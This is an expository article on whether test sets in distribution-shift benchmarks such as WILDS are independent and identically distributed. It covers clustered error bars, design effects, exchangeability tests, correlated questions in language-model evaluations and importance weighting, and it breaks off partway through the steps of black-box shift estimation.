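# Whether test data in distribution-shift benchmarks are independent and identically distributed, and how to stress-test methods that assume it

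## What it means for test data to be independent and identically distributed

In statistics, a set of observations is independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., when every observation comes from the same probability distribution and no observation carries information about another. Machine learning relies heavily on this assumption. A developer trains a model on some examples and measures its accuracy on others that were held back, assuming that both sets come from the same distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe such a test as providing a guarantee about the model's average performance on future data from the training distribution. The guarantee does not extend to data from other distributions, which are common in practice, such as when a model is used in a new hospital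 or with a new camera.

Distribution-shift benchmarks deliberately use test data from a different distribution than the training data. Most of them keep the rest of the i.i.d. assumption, treating the test examples as independent draws from a single distribution. A method's measured advantage can depend on whether that assumption holds.

### Coins, cards and exchangeability

If you flip one coin 100 times, the results are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This is true even if the coin is loaded, because a coin that lands heads 70% of the time has the same 70% chance on every flip. If you switch to a differently loaded coin after flip 50, the flips are still independent but no longer share a distribution. If you instead flip one coin 50 times and write each result down twice, all 100 entries have the same distribution, but they are not independent because half of them are copies,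 and the record contains only as much information as 50 flips.

Exchangeability is a weaker property than being independent and identically distributed. A sequence is exchangeable if it has the same joint probability in any order. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, because every order of the 52 cards is equally likely, but they aren't independent. If the first three cards are kings, the chance that the fourth is a king drops from 4 in 52 to 1 in 49.

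A sequence can also be dependent only because nobody knows which distribution it comes from. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. Someone takes out a coin without looking and keeps flipping it. The first flip has a 50% chance of heads. After one head, the chance of a second is 82%, because the first head is evidence about the coin. Tell the observer which coin it is and the dependence vanishes. This is why independence claims about test data come with a rider: independent *given* the distribution. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence (of any data met in practice) has this two-stage structure. Vovk (2025), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, writes it as

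$$R = \int Q^{\infty}\,\mu(dQ),$$

where $R$ is the exchangeable distribution of the whole sequence, $Q^{\infty}$ stands for endless i.i.d. draws from $Q$, and $\mu$ is the lottery that picks $Q$.

Vovk shows that exchangeability and the i.i.d. assumption can differ greatly for finite data. A random shuffle of the integers from 1 to $N$ is exchangeable and always contains each integer exactly once. I.i.d. draws produce such a sequence with probability at most $N!/N^N$, which is already about 0.6% for $N = 7$. *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) states that a single sequence is not enough to tell whether data are i.i.d. or merely exchangeable. That fits sequences that could continue indefinitely, but Vovk's counterexample, like a test set, has a fixed length.

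Vovk notes in passing that anyone can make data exchangeable by permuting them at random, but the result may still be very far from i.i.d. For example, shuffling a test set of 20 images from each of 30 patients makes the images exchangeable, but they still come from only 30 patients.

### Three claims inside one assumption

The labelled training data come from the source distribution $P$, and the test data come from the target distribution $Q$. The $i$-th of $n$ test examples is $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$, an input with its label, drawn from a distribution $Q_i$. Some methods may also use an adaptation sample of target examples $a_1, \dots, a_m$, labelled or not, before or during the test. The statement "the test data are i.i.d." usually combines three claims.

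1. The test data share the training distribution: $Q = P$.
2. The target is fixed: $Q_1 = Q_2 = \dots = Q_n = Q$, and every $a_j$ comes from $Q$ as well.
3. The test examples are independent given their distributions: $\Pr(z_1, \dots, z_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(z_i)$.

If the second and third both hold, the product becomes $\prod_i Q(z_i)$, which is the i.i.d. assumption for the target alone.

Shift benchmarks drop $Q = P$ and keep the rest. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, do it in two formulas:

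$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d.$$

Each domain $d$, such as a hospital or a camera, has a fixed distribution $P_d$, and only the mixing weights $q_d$ differ between training and test. In this notation the target distribution is fixed, but only the word "drawn" implies that the test examples are independent. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) states the assumption more explicitly, since its method receives an unlabelled sample drawn i.i.d. from the target distribution.

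Either assumption, that the target distribution is fixed or that the samples are independent, can fail while the other holds. *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) distinguishes four settings for test-time adaptation, in which a model keeps adjusting itself to unlabelled test batches as they arrive. The target distribution is either fixed or drifting, and the batches are either i.i.d. or skewed so that a few classes dominate each one. The paper calls the combination of drift and skew the most realistic of the four. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) makes the same distinction using physical causes. Changing light and weather alter the distribution, while consecutive video frames resemble each other in any weather.

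### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

$Q$ can differ from $P$ in several ways, and one example from Lipton and colleagues illustrates them all. In August a clinic trains a model to predict pneumonia from chest X-rays. The input $x$ is the image, and the label $y$ records whether a physician diagnosed pneumonia. Physicians diagnosed it in 0.1% of the training patients. In January the same model flags 5% of patients. Lower-case $p$ refers to August and $q$ to January.

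| Kind of shift | What stays the same | What changes | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$ | the inputs, $q(x) \neq p(x)$ | The clinic takes on many older patients; the images differ, but any given image carries the same chance of pneumonia |
| Label shift | $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$ | the class proportions, $q(y) \neq p(y)$ | An outbreak; more patients have pneumonia, and it looks the same on film |
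| Concept shift | in the simplest case, $q(x) = p(x)$ | the relation of label to input, $q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x)$ | Physicians adopt a looser criterion and diagnose pneumonia from images they would have passed in August |

The older patients or the outbreak could explain the jump to 5%, but the looser criterion alone could not. A fixed model flags the same share of images when the mix of images is the same, so the flag rate would have stayed at 0.1% even as some of its predictions became wrong. Unlabelled data cannot reveal that kind of change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any learning system, since no system can be robust to arbitrary changes in how labels depend on inputs.

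It also matters whether the shift comes from older patients or from an outbreak. Lipton and colleagues consider the case where the only input is whether the patient coughs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.9%. When 5% have it, that probability rises to 32%. A correction built for covariate shift would keep it at 0.9%, because it assumes that $p(y \mid x)$ stays constant.

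The categories are imprecise. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) restates the taxonomy of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, in which concept shift also covers the case where the class proportions stay the same but the appearance of a class changes. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual definition fails where source and target inputs do not overlap. For example, if January's images come from a scanner unlike any in use in August, there is no August value of $p(y \mid x)$ to compare with.

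All of these compare one distribution with another, so they don't violate the fixed-target or independence assumptions. The January data can differ from the August data and still come from a single distribution. But if the outbreak grows during January and the test set covers the whole month, label shift occurs *within* the test data, and the target is no longer fixed.

### Where an evaluation relies on the fixed target and independence

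Scoring comes first, because every benchmark does it. The usual score is an average over test examples, $\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$. A fixed target gives this average its meaning, as an estimate of the expected score under $Q$. Without one, the average describes whatever blend of conditions the test set happened to contain. Independence is what justifies the error bar. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as draws from a larger population, which gives the standard error

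$$SE = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s)/n}.$$

Many test sets consist of clusters, groups of examples that share an origin such as a slide, camera, user or document and so tend to be right or wrong together. Write $d_i = s_i - \bar{s}$ for the distance of example $i$'s score from the average. Miller's correction multiplies these distances for every two different examples in the same cluster and adds the products to the squared standard error:

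$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\substack{i \neq j \\ \text{same cluster}}} d_i\, d_j.$$

If a cluster's examples fail together, the products are mostly positive and the error bar grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller finds a clustered standard error of 1.34 against a naive 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, the difference is only about 10%. The presence of clusters doesn't show how much the dependence matters, so one has to measure it.

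The same loss can be put as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted independent examples that would give the same precision as the actual sample. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, use the approximation

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1 + (\bar{m} - 1)\rho},$$

with $\bar{m}$ the average cluster size and $\rho$ the correlation within clusters. Their example has 600 EEG epochs, short stretches of brain recording, from 30 people. With 20 epochs per person and $\rho = 0.6$, the effective sample size is about 48, and an honest error bar is some 3.5 times as wide as the one computed from 600. The formula wants clusters of roughly equal size, and $\rho$ is rarely known with any precision, so Baygin and colleagues would rather take the number of people as the main reference. Model rankings can dissolve under this kind of accounting. De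 Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, generated 6,690 questions on industrial maintenance from 118 expert-written rules and put the effective sample size at about 130. Their three best language models lie within one point of each other, and tests at the level of rules cannot separate them.

The assumption also matters during learning, for methods that use an adaptation sample. Lipton and colleagues' method takes unlabelled January X-rays, counts how often the August model predicts each class, and combines those counts with the model's known error rates to solve for the new class proportions. It then retrains with weights $q(y)/p(y)$. Their error bound contains a term that shrinks like $\log m / m$, where $m$ is the number of target examples, and the proof requires those examples to be independent. Five hundred X-rays from fifty patients may therefore give a much less accurate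 estimate than 500 independent X-rays would. If the sample comes from the first week of January and the test data from the last, a bigger sample won't help, because it only makes the estimate of the first week's class proportions more precise.

Combining models has the same structure on a smaller scale. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, train an ensemble of prediction heads on one shared network, score each head on a handful of labelled target examples, and give head $k$ the weight

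$$w_k \propto \exp(-L_k),$$

where, for classification, $L_k$ is the number of examples the head got wrong. The weighted ensemble then handles new inputs, so the handful and the new inputs had better share a target. Independence enters through the exponent. Each extra mistake divides a head's weight by $e$, about 2.7. If three of the examples are near-copies of one another and a head fails on all three, its weight drops by a factor of 20 on what is really one piece of evidence. Lee and colleagues note that standard results on such weights settling on the best heads assume i.i.d. data, and that this can still hold when the target differs from the training distribution.

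### How real data break these assumptions

Five kinds of violation recur.

- Clusters: two retinal scans come from the same patient, or, as in *ADVMEM* (2025), consecutive surveillance frames show the same object.
- Drift over time: the share of pneumonia patients rises from the first test week to the last.
- A mixture of sources: the test set pools three hospitals, each with its own equipment and patients.
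- Adaptation data from elsewhere: a method tunes itself on images from one hospital, and the test images come from another.
- Data selected by the model or in response to it: a method asks for labels on exactly those inputs where its ensemble members disagree most.

The oldest objection to the IID assumption is that distributions drift. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, recalls that Leibniz raised it with Jacob Bernoulli, arguing that probabilities change because their causes do.

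A mixture of data from several hospitals can still be i.i.d. If the hospital for each test example is chosen at random with the same weights, the pool is itself one distribution and the draws are i.i.d., as in the WILDS formulas. Problems arise when the weights change during sampling, or when a claim about hospitals in general rests on a test set from only three. Baygin and colleagues point out that holding out each of three centres in turn gives three valuable experiments but not a precise picture of all possible centres.

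Selection can also happen without an algorithm. Researchers who revise their model after looking at test scores tend to keep revisions that scored well on that test set by chance, and after enough rounds the best score is partly noise. Lee and colleagues concede that examples chosen for labeling by disagreement are "no longer strictly i.i.d." but regard this as harmless in practice, because the choice changes only which points get labels, not the weighting rule. That conclusion seems hasty, because a head's error count on inputs chosen for disagreement need not reflect its error rate on ordinary ones.

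### Gain and stress test

A method's gain is its score minus the baseline's score on the same test data $T$:

$$G(T) = S_{\text{method}}(T) - S_{\text{baseline}}(T).$$

The baseline is usually empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training on the average loss. Testing a method and its baseline on the same data makes the comparison more precise as well as fairer. Two models tend to score worse on the same questions, and this shared difficulty cancels in the difference between their scores. By Miller's formula for paired scores, if the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them question by question halves the variance of the difference. Pairing does not remove clustering, because a method that happens to suit one hospital's scanner improves the scores on all of that hospital's images at once. The error bar on a gain therefore needs the clustered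 formula too.

D'Amour and colleagues use "stress test" broadly, for evaluations that probe a model with specially designed inputs. They distinguish comparisons between subgroups, tests on a shifted distribution, and checks of how the output changes when someone modifies a single input. For questions about the i.i.d. assumption, a narrower definition works better, in which a stress test repeats the evaluation with one property of the test data deliberately changed and the rest held fixed. The test then measures how much the method's gain over a baseline changes. Suppose a method scores 80 and the baseline 74 on shuffled images, but they score 72 and 71 on the same images in date order. The method loses eight points and the baseline loses three, so the gain falls from six points to one. If both had lost eight, the date order would have made the task harder without changing the gain.

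## The WILDS test sets and how many independent examples they contain

WILDS formally defines each test set as draws from a fixed mixture of domains. In the actual test files, however, thousands of examples share a tissue slide, a camera or an author, so the number of slides, cameras or authors limits how precisely anyone can measure a method's gain.

### Slides, cameras and reviewers

The Camelyon17 task is to say whether a patch, a small square image of lymph-node tissue, contains breast cancer. Koh and colleagues used 50 digitised slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. They trained on three hospitals, tuned on a fourth and tested on the fifth, which they picked because its images looked the most distinctive. The test set has 85,054 patches, all from that hospital's ten slides. Each patch is 96 pixels wide and starts 32 pixels after the last, so neighbours can share two thirds of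 their pixels, although their labels describe different central squares. Slides with large tumours supply more patches than others.

iWildCam consists of photographs from camera traps, which fire when something moves, and the task is to name the species. Its test set has 42,791 photographs from 48 cameras, which Koh and colleagues separated from the training cameras at random. The traps shoot in short bursts. The metadata record which burst a photograph belongs to, but the score treats every photograph on its own. Even the labels can be dependent, because some ecologists give a whole burst the same species, including frames where the animal has already left.

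In the Amazon dataset, a model predicts star ratings from the text of reviews. The test set has 75 reviews from each of 1,334 reviewers. Koh and colleagues deleted reviews with identical text by the same reviewer to keep the effective sample size per reviewer high. They also score models by the 10th percentile of per-reviewer accuracy, which makes the reviewer the unit of interest.

| Test set | Examples | Clusters | Average per cluster | ERM score |
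|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 85,054 patches | 10 slides | 8,505 | 70.3% accuracy |
| iWildCam | 42,791 photographs | 48 cameras | 891 | 31.0 macro F1 |
| Amazon | 100,050 reviews | 1,334 reviewers | 75 | 53.8% accuracy, 10th-percentile reviewer |

Macro F1 averages a per-species score that combines precision and recall, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

iWildCam offers a direct check on whether the clusters matter. Its validation set comes from 32 other cameras, also assigned at random, so the same model should score about equally well on both sets. Koh and colleagues report an average accuracy of 62.7% on the validation cameras and 71.6% on the test cameras. If the photographs were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.45 points, and the gap would be some 20 standard errors wide. Koh and colleagues explain it partly by the share of empty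 photographs, which varies from camera to camera. Which cameras end up in the test set clearly matters a lot, and an error bar computed from 42,791 photographs misses it.

### What WILDS 2.0 added

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets and left the labelled test sets alone. Methods can use these examples as an adaptation sample. Where they come from depends on the dataset:

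- Camelyon17: 600,030 patches from 90 other slides of the test hospital, along with patches from the other four hospitals.
- iWildCam: 819,120 photographs from 3,215 other cameras, none of them a test camera.
- Amazon: 268,761 further reviews by the test reviewers, and about 3.2 million by other people.

For iWildCam, the adaptation sample comes from different places than the test data. For Camelyon17, it comes from the same hospital as the test data but has different class proportions. Koh and colleagues balanced the test set so that half the patches contain tumour, whereas Sagawa and colleagues sampled the unlabelled patches uniformly and expect about 95% of them to be normal tissue. The fixed-target assumption therefore fails even in the benchmark's most favourable case. CivilComments, where the task is to spot toxic comments, has a different problem. Its adaptation sample and test set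 share clusters, because 140,082 of the unlabelled comments come from the same articles as the test comments.

Sagawa and colleagues then compared adaptation methods with ERM, using unlabelled data from the target domains where it was available. In Noisy Student, a trained model labels the unlabelled images and a new model learns from those labels. SwAV pre-trains on unlabelled images, and masked language modelling pre-trains on unlabelled text. DANN penalises internal features that reveal whether an example comes from the source or the target.

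| Dataset and score | Unlabelled data from | ERM | Noisy Student | Pre-training | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | test hospital | 82.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 | 68.4 |
| FMoW (satellite images), worst-region accuracy | test years | 34.8 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 34.6 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | other cameras | 32.2 | 32.1 | 29.0 | 31.9 |
| Amazon, 10th-percentile accuracy | test reviewers | 54.2 | not run | 53.9 | 53.3 |

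Most methods failed to beat ERM, and the only clear gains were on Camelyon17 and FMoW. Having unlabelled data from the target doesn't seem to be enough for adaptation to work. Methods had reviews by the test reviewers on Amazon, and satellite images of the test countries on PovertyMap, a dataset on predicting wealth, but gained nothing on either. For iWildCam, Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the different cameras may explain the result, since the original experiments with FixMatch, a related self-training method, drew labelled and unlabelled data from one distribution.

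Class proportions may partly explain DANN's poor result on Camelyon17. DANN tries to make source and target features look alike. If half the source patches contain tumour but only 5% of the target patches do, the features can match perfectly only if some tumour is confused with normal tissue. Rerunning DANN with class-balanced unlabelled patches would test this explanation.

SwAV's gain on Camelyon17 also depends on the baseline. ERM scored 70.8% without data augmentation (random changes to the colours and content of training images) and 82.0% with it. SwAV's gain is 9.4 points over ERM with augmentation and would be 20.6 over ERM without it.

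### The design effect

How precise is a score based on 85,054 patches from ten slides? Suppose a test set has $k$ clusters of $m$ examples each, so that $n = km$. Every score has variance $\sigma^2$, two scores from the same cluster have correlation $\rho$, and scores from different clusters are uncorrelated. The variance of the average is the sum of all variances and covariances divided by $n^2$. There are $n$ variances, and each of the $n$ examples has $m - 1$ cluster-mates, which gives $n(m-1)$ covariances of size $\rho\sigma^2$:

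$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. The standard error grows by the square root of this factor. The design effect is also the denominator in Baygin and colleagues' formula for the effective sample size.

On Camelyon17, $m$ is about 8,505, so even a tiny correlation has a large effect. At the ERM accuracy of 70.3%, the naive standard error is $\sqrt{0.703 \times 0.297 / 85{,}054}$, or 0.16 percentage points.

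| Correlation within a slide | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 85,054 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 86 | about 990 | 1.45 |
| 0.05 | 426 | about 200 | 3.24 |

With only ten slides, a 95% interval should use the $t$ distribution with nine degrees of freedom. That gives roughly ±3.3 points at $\rho = 0.01$ and ±7.3 points at $\rho = 0.05$, compared with ±0.3 for the naive interval.

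Cutting more patches from the same slides would hardly increase the effective sample size, which is already close to its limit. As $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches $k/\rho$, which is 1,000 for ten slides at $\rho = 0.01$ and 200 at $\rho = 0.05$.

Unequal cluster sizes reduce the effective sample size further. For clusters of sizes $m_1, \dots, m_k$, the $m$ in the design effect becomes $\sum_c m_c^2 / n$, which is larger than the average size. If one slide supplied half of all patches and the other nine shared the rest equally, the ten slides would provide about as much information as 3.6 slides of equal size when $\rho$ is not negligible.

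The values 0.01 and 0.05 are assumptions, but the Amazon results allow a rough estimate of the correlation from data. Koh and colleagues report an average accuracy of 71.9% and calculate that, if reviewers differed only by chance, the reviewer at the 10th percentile would have an accuracy of 65.4%, but the actual figure is 53.8%. If accuracies across reviewers follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 14 points, compared with about 5 from chance alone. The ratio of the variances is the design effect, about 7.4, and solving for the correlation gives $\rho \approx 0.09$. The bell curve is a crude fit, since the worst reviewer is at 12%, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

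With a correlation of 0.09, the Amazon test set is still equivalent to about 13,500 independent reviews, and the standard error of its average accuracy is 0.4 points. The correlation does little harm here because the test set has 1,334 reviewers. On Camelyon17, the same correlation would reduce the effective sample size to about 110.

What does this do to the gains? At $\rho = 0.05$, and treating the two models' errors as unrelated, SwAV's gain of 9.4 points has a standard error of about 3.4 and Noisy Student's 4.7 points one of about 3.6. SwAV's gain looks real for this hospital, while Noisy Student's could be an accident of which ten slides the test set contains. At $\rho = 0.01$ both look real. Pairing the scores patch by patch would probably narrow these error bars. For that, Miller gives a paired version of the clustered formula. With $g_i$ the difference between the two models' scores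 on example $i$ and $\bar{g}$ the average gain,

$$SE_{\text{gain}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in c}(g_i - \bar{g})\Bigr)^2}.$$

The formula adds up the differences within each slide before squaring, so the calculation uses ten numbers, one per slide. The standard deviations that Sagawa and colleagues report next to their scores instead measure how much the score changes when someone retrains the model with another random seed and tests it on the same ten slides.

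### The cluster bootstrap and the single test hospital

The design effect assumes a single correlation and a score that is a plain average. Macro F1 and 10th-percentile accuracy are not plain averages, and for them the cluster bootstrap is easier. On Camelyon17 it would go like this:

1. Draw ten slides from the ten with replacement, so that some appear twice and others drop out.
2. Take all patches from each drawn slide, with both models' predictions, and compute the gain.
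3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the resulting gains estimates the standard error.

A bootstrap that redraws single patches treats them as independent, so it gives the naive 0.16 points again. On iWildCam, the bootstrap should redraw cameras rather than bursts, because all bursts from one camera share a background and a local set of animals.

Ten slides are few for the bootstrap. With clusters of equal size, the bootstrap variance is on average nine tenths of what it should be, which makes the standard error about 5% too small. More seriously, the bootstrap can only reuse the slides in the sample. If one slide in thirty has a staining fault that ruins a method's predictions, a sample of ten will probably not include a faulty slide, and resampling then cannot reveal the problem.

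All of this concerns other slides from the same hospital. People usually want to know how a method does at new hospitals, and for that question the variance has three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) \approx \frac{\tau^2}{H} + \frac{\omega^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance between hospitals, $\omega^2$ the variance between slides within a hospital and $\sigma_e^2$ what remains between patches, for $H$ hospitals, $S$ slides and $n$ patches in total. Camelyon17 has $H = 1$, so more slides and patches leave the first term untouched. Nor can the test data reveal how large $\tau^2$ is, because estimating a variance takes at least two observations. A bootstrap over hospitals would draw the same hospital every time and report a standard error of exactly zero.

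The validation hospital gives some idea of how much results vary between hospitals. Koh and colleagues found that ERM scored 84.9% there and 70.3% at the test hospital. CORAL, which penalises differences between the features of the training hospitals, beat ERM by 1.3 points at the validation hospital but scored 10.8 points lower than ERM at the test hospital. Only the second difference is larger than the noise from random seeds. The two hospitals are not fully comparable, because Koh and colleagues tuned the models on the validation hospital and chose the test hospital for its unusual appearance. Still, swapping them could have turned CORAL's large loss into a small gain. Koh and colleagues warn that testing on a single new hospital may be insufficient.

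PovertyMap has a better design. It covers 23 African countries, and Koh and colleagues rotate which ones they hold out across five folds, so the reported spread includes variation between groups of countries. They note that this can make comparisons look noisier than they are, because a hard fold is hard for every method. Computing the gain within each fold first removes most of this extra noise. Camelyon17 would allow the same rotation over its five hospitals. That rotation matters for other methods too, including DivDis, an ensemble method whose evidence also comes partly from Camelyon17.

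### Formal tests of exchangeability

Unlike the calculations so far, statistical tests of exchangeability don't require knowing what the clusters are, because they check for patterns in the order of the data.

One family of tests for exchangeability works like betting against it. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues, 2012) builds on a procedure that Vovk and colleagues published in 2003. Examples arrive one at a time, and each gets a strangeness score, which is its distance to the nearest example of the same class divided by its distance to the nearest example of another class. The p-value of a new example is the share of examples so far that are stranger, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

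A gambler then bets that they aren't. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by $f_i(p_i)$ at each step:

$$S_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i(p_i), \qquad \int_0^1 f_i(p)\,dp = 1.$$

The integral makes the bet fair, so the gambler's expected profit on exchangeable data is zero. With $f(p) = \tfrac{1}{2}p^{-1/2}$, for example, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5 and a p-value of 0.81 cuts it to 56%. The gambler's capital over time is called a conformal test martingale. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches $C$ on exchangeable data is at most $1/C$, so a capital of 100 is strong evidence against exchangeability.

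Fedorova and colleagues tried this on the USPS dataset, 9,298 handwritten digits from American zip codes. With a mixture of fixed betting functions, the capital reached $2.0 \times 10^{10}$ on the images in their original order, with the 7,291 training images before the 2,007 test images. After a random shuffle, it ended at about 0.01. Both runs used the same digits, so the evidence comes entirely from their order. To tell whether the handwriting drifted gradually or changed abruptly where the test file begins, one would have to look at when the capital grew, not just its final value.

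The choice of bet also matters, because the fixed functions make money only when there are many small p-values, meaning many strange examples. A near-copy of an earlier image is the opposite of strange, so it gets a high p-value, and these functions lose money on it. Fedorova and colleagues propose a "plug-in" bet, which estimates the distribution of the p-values so far and bets on any peak in it. They prove that, if the p-values settle into a stable distribution and the estimate converges to it, the money from this bet eventually grows at least as fast as the money from any fixed one. The plug-in bet earned less on USPS, $3.9 \times 10^8$, but they found its flexibility necessary on a second dataset, of satellite data.

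Cummings, Snorrason and Mueller (2023), in *Detecting Dataset Drift and Non-IID Sampling via k-Nearest Neighbors*, start from the simpler idea that if order doesn't matter, similar examples should be no closer together in the file than any others. Their test uses only the features to find each example's ten nearest neighbours. It then counts how many positions separate the example from each neighbour in the file, and compares those distances with the distances between arbitrary pairs. It repeats the calculation on 25 random shuffles and smooths the result to get a p-value.

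They ran the test 50 times on each of several arrangements of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It gave low p-values in nearly every run when the images were sorted by class, when the class proportions drifted, and when 250 consecutive aeroplanes were placed in the middle of an otherwise random set. The p-values were evenly spread when the images were drawn randomly, as they should be. In simulations, the test also detected a sudden change in variance, which a standard autocorrelation test had difficulty detecting. These violations are fairly blatant, and they designed the test for this kind of pattern, so the results provide little evidence about its power against mild dependence.

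Passing such a test does not show that data are i.i.d., because no test can detect every kind of violation, as Cummings and colleagues state. Shuffling alone can hide a violation. In random order, the 85,054 Camelyon17 patches should pass both tests, apart from the usual false alarms, although they still come from ten slides. The nearest-neighbour test also does not use labels, so it cannot detect a pure concept shift, such as a change of diagnostic criterion.

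A rejection also has limits, because it shows that the order of the data matters but not whether a method's gain depends on that order. USPS fails the test by a wide margin, yet the performance gap between two classifiers might be the same in any order. These tests are most useful when the data has no record of origin, or for finding the part of the file where something changed, which Cummings and colleagues suggest doing by scoring each example separately. WILDS supplies slide, camera and reviewer identifiers, so one can measure the correlation directly.

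### Correlated questions in language-model evaluations

Tests of language models often contain clusters as well, because writing several questions about one text takes less work than finding a new text for each. We can calculate the correlation within clusters, $\rho$, from Miller's error bars for three such tests. The squared ratio of the clustered to the naive standard error is the design effect, and combining it with the number of questions per cluster gives $\rho$. We can do the same for DiagnosticIQ, De Silva and colleagues' maintenance test, starting from their estimate of its effective sample size.

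| Test | Questions | Clusters | Design effect | Implied correlation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 3.5 | 0.3 | 700 |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 9.3 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| DiagnosticIQ | 6,690 | 118 rules | 51 | 0.9 | 130 |

The correlations are approximate because the conversion assumes clusters of equal size, but the differences between them make sense. MGSM has the same grade-school maths problems in ten languages, and a model that can solve a problem in French can often solve it in German. Questions generated from one rule are almost copies. DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but a smaller effective sample size. All four correlations are higher than the 0.05 used in the Camelyon17 calculation, which suggests that 0.05 is not an extreme assumption, though it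 doesn't establish the actual correlation between tissue patches.

Evaluators often have a model answer each question several times because its answers vary, and these repeated answers also form clusters. Miller points out that pooling them as if they were answers to separate questions gives a wrong standard error. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the variance of the average by a third, and infinitely many would cut it by two thirds. The correlation between two answers to the same question is one third, so by the same $k/\rho$ ceiling as before, 100 questions can never be worth more than 300 independent answers.

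Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions, and argues that the confidence intervals in Meta's Llama 3 technical report are probably too narrow for reading-comprehension tests. Clusters are easy to count when questions visibly share a passage, but harder when they share something nobody recorded, such as a template, a source document or the habits of one question writer. The evaluator then has to choose the clusters, and dividing the questions too finely makes the error bar too small.

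## Reweighting training data to match the target distribution

Clusters make a gain harder to measure. For methods that learn from an adaptation sample, a violation of the i.i.d. assumption can also change the gain itself. Importance weighting, the classic method of this kind, trains on source data but weights each example according to how common such examples are in the target.

### Importance weights

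Write $\ell(f(x), y)$ for the loss of a model $f$ on one example. The model's risk on the target is its average loss under $Q$, and multiplying and dividing by $p(x,y)$ turns that into an average under $P$:

$$R_Q(f) = \sum_{x,y} q(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y) = \mathbb{E}_P\bigl[w(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y)\bigr].$$

With the right weights $w = q/p$, a training procedure can therefore minimise the target risk using only source examples.

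The division requires $p(x,y) > 0$ wherever $q(x,y) > 0$, which is called the support condition. Suppose physicians in August never diagnosed pneumonia from a certain faint shadow, but in January they always do. The August data then contain no positive example with that shadow, so reweighting cannot supply one.

The assumed type of shift determines what one has to estimate. Under covariate shift the weight reduces to $q(x)/p(x)$, and under label shift to $q(y)/p(y)$. In both cases unlabelled target data can be enough. If the relation between inputs and labels may change freely, estimating the weights takes some information about target labels. (Other methods put weights on whole groups of training examples, or on the members of an ensemble.)

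Uneven weights waste data. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single example carries nearly all the weight. The same formula reduced ten unequal Camelyon17 slides to 3.6. At the clinic, where pneumonia rose from 0.1% to 5%, each positive X-ray gets a weight of 50 and each negative one a weight of 0.95. Of 100,000 X-rays, only 100 are positive, and the effective sample size is about 29,000.

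The effective sample size accounts only for uneven weights, not for clusters. A high value also doesn't mean that the weights are correct, because equal weights always give the maximum, even when the target distribution is nothing like the source.

### Black-box shift estimation

Lipton and colleagues call their method for label shift "black-box shift estimation" because it uses only a classifier's predictions.

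1. Split the labelled source data in two and train a classifier on the first half.
2. On the second half, build the confusion matrix $C$, where $C_{ij}$ is the share of examples with prediction $i$ and true label $j$.
3. Run the classifier on the unlabelled target sample and record the share $\mu_i$ of each predicted class.
4. Solve $C w = \mu$ for the class weights, so $w = C^{-1}\mu$, and set any negative weight to zero. If $C$ is too close to singular, leave all weights at 1.
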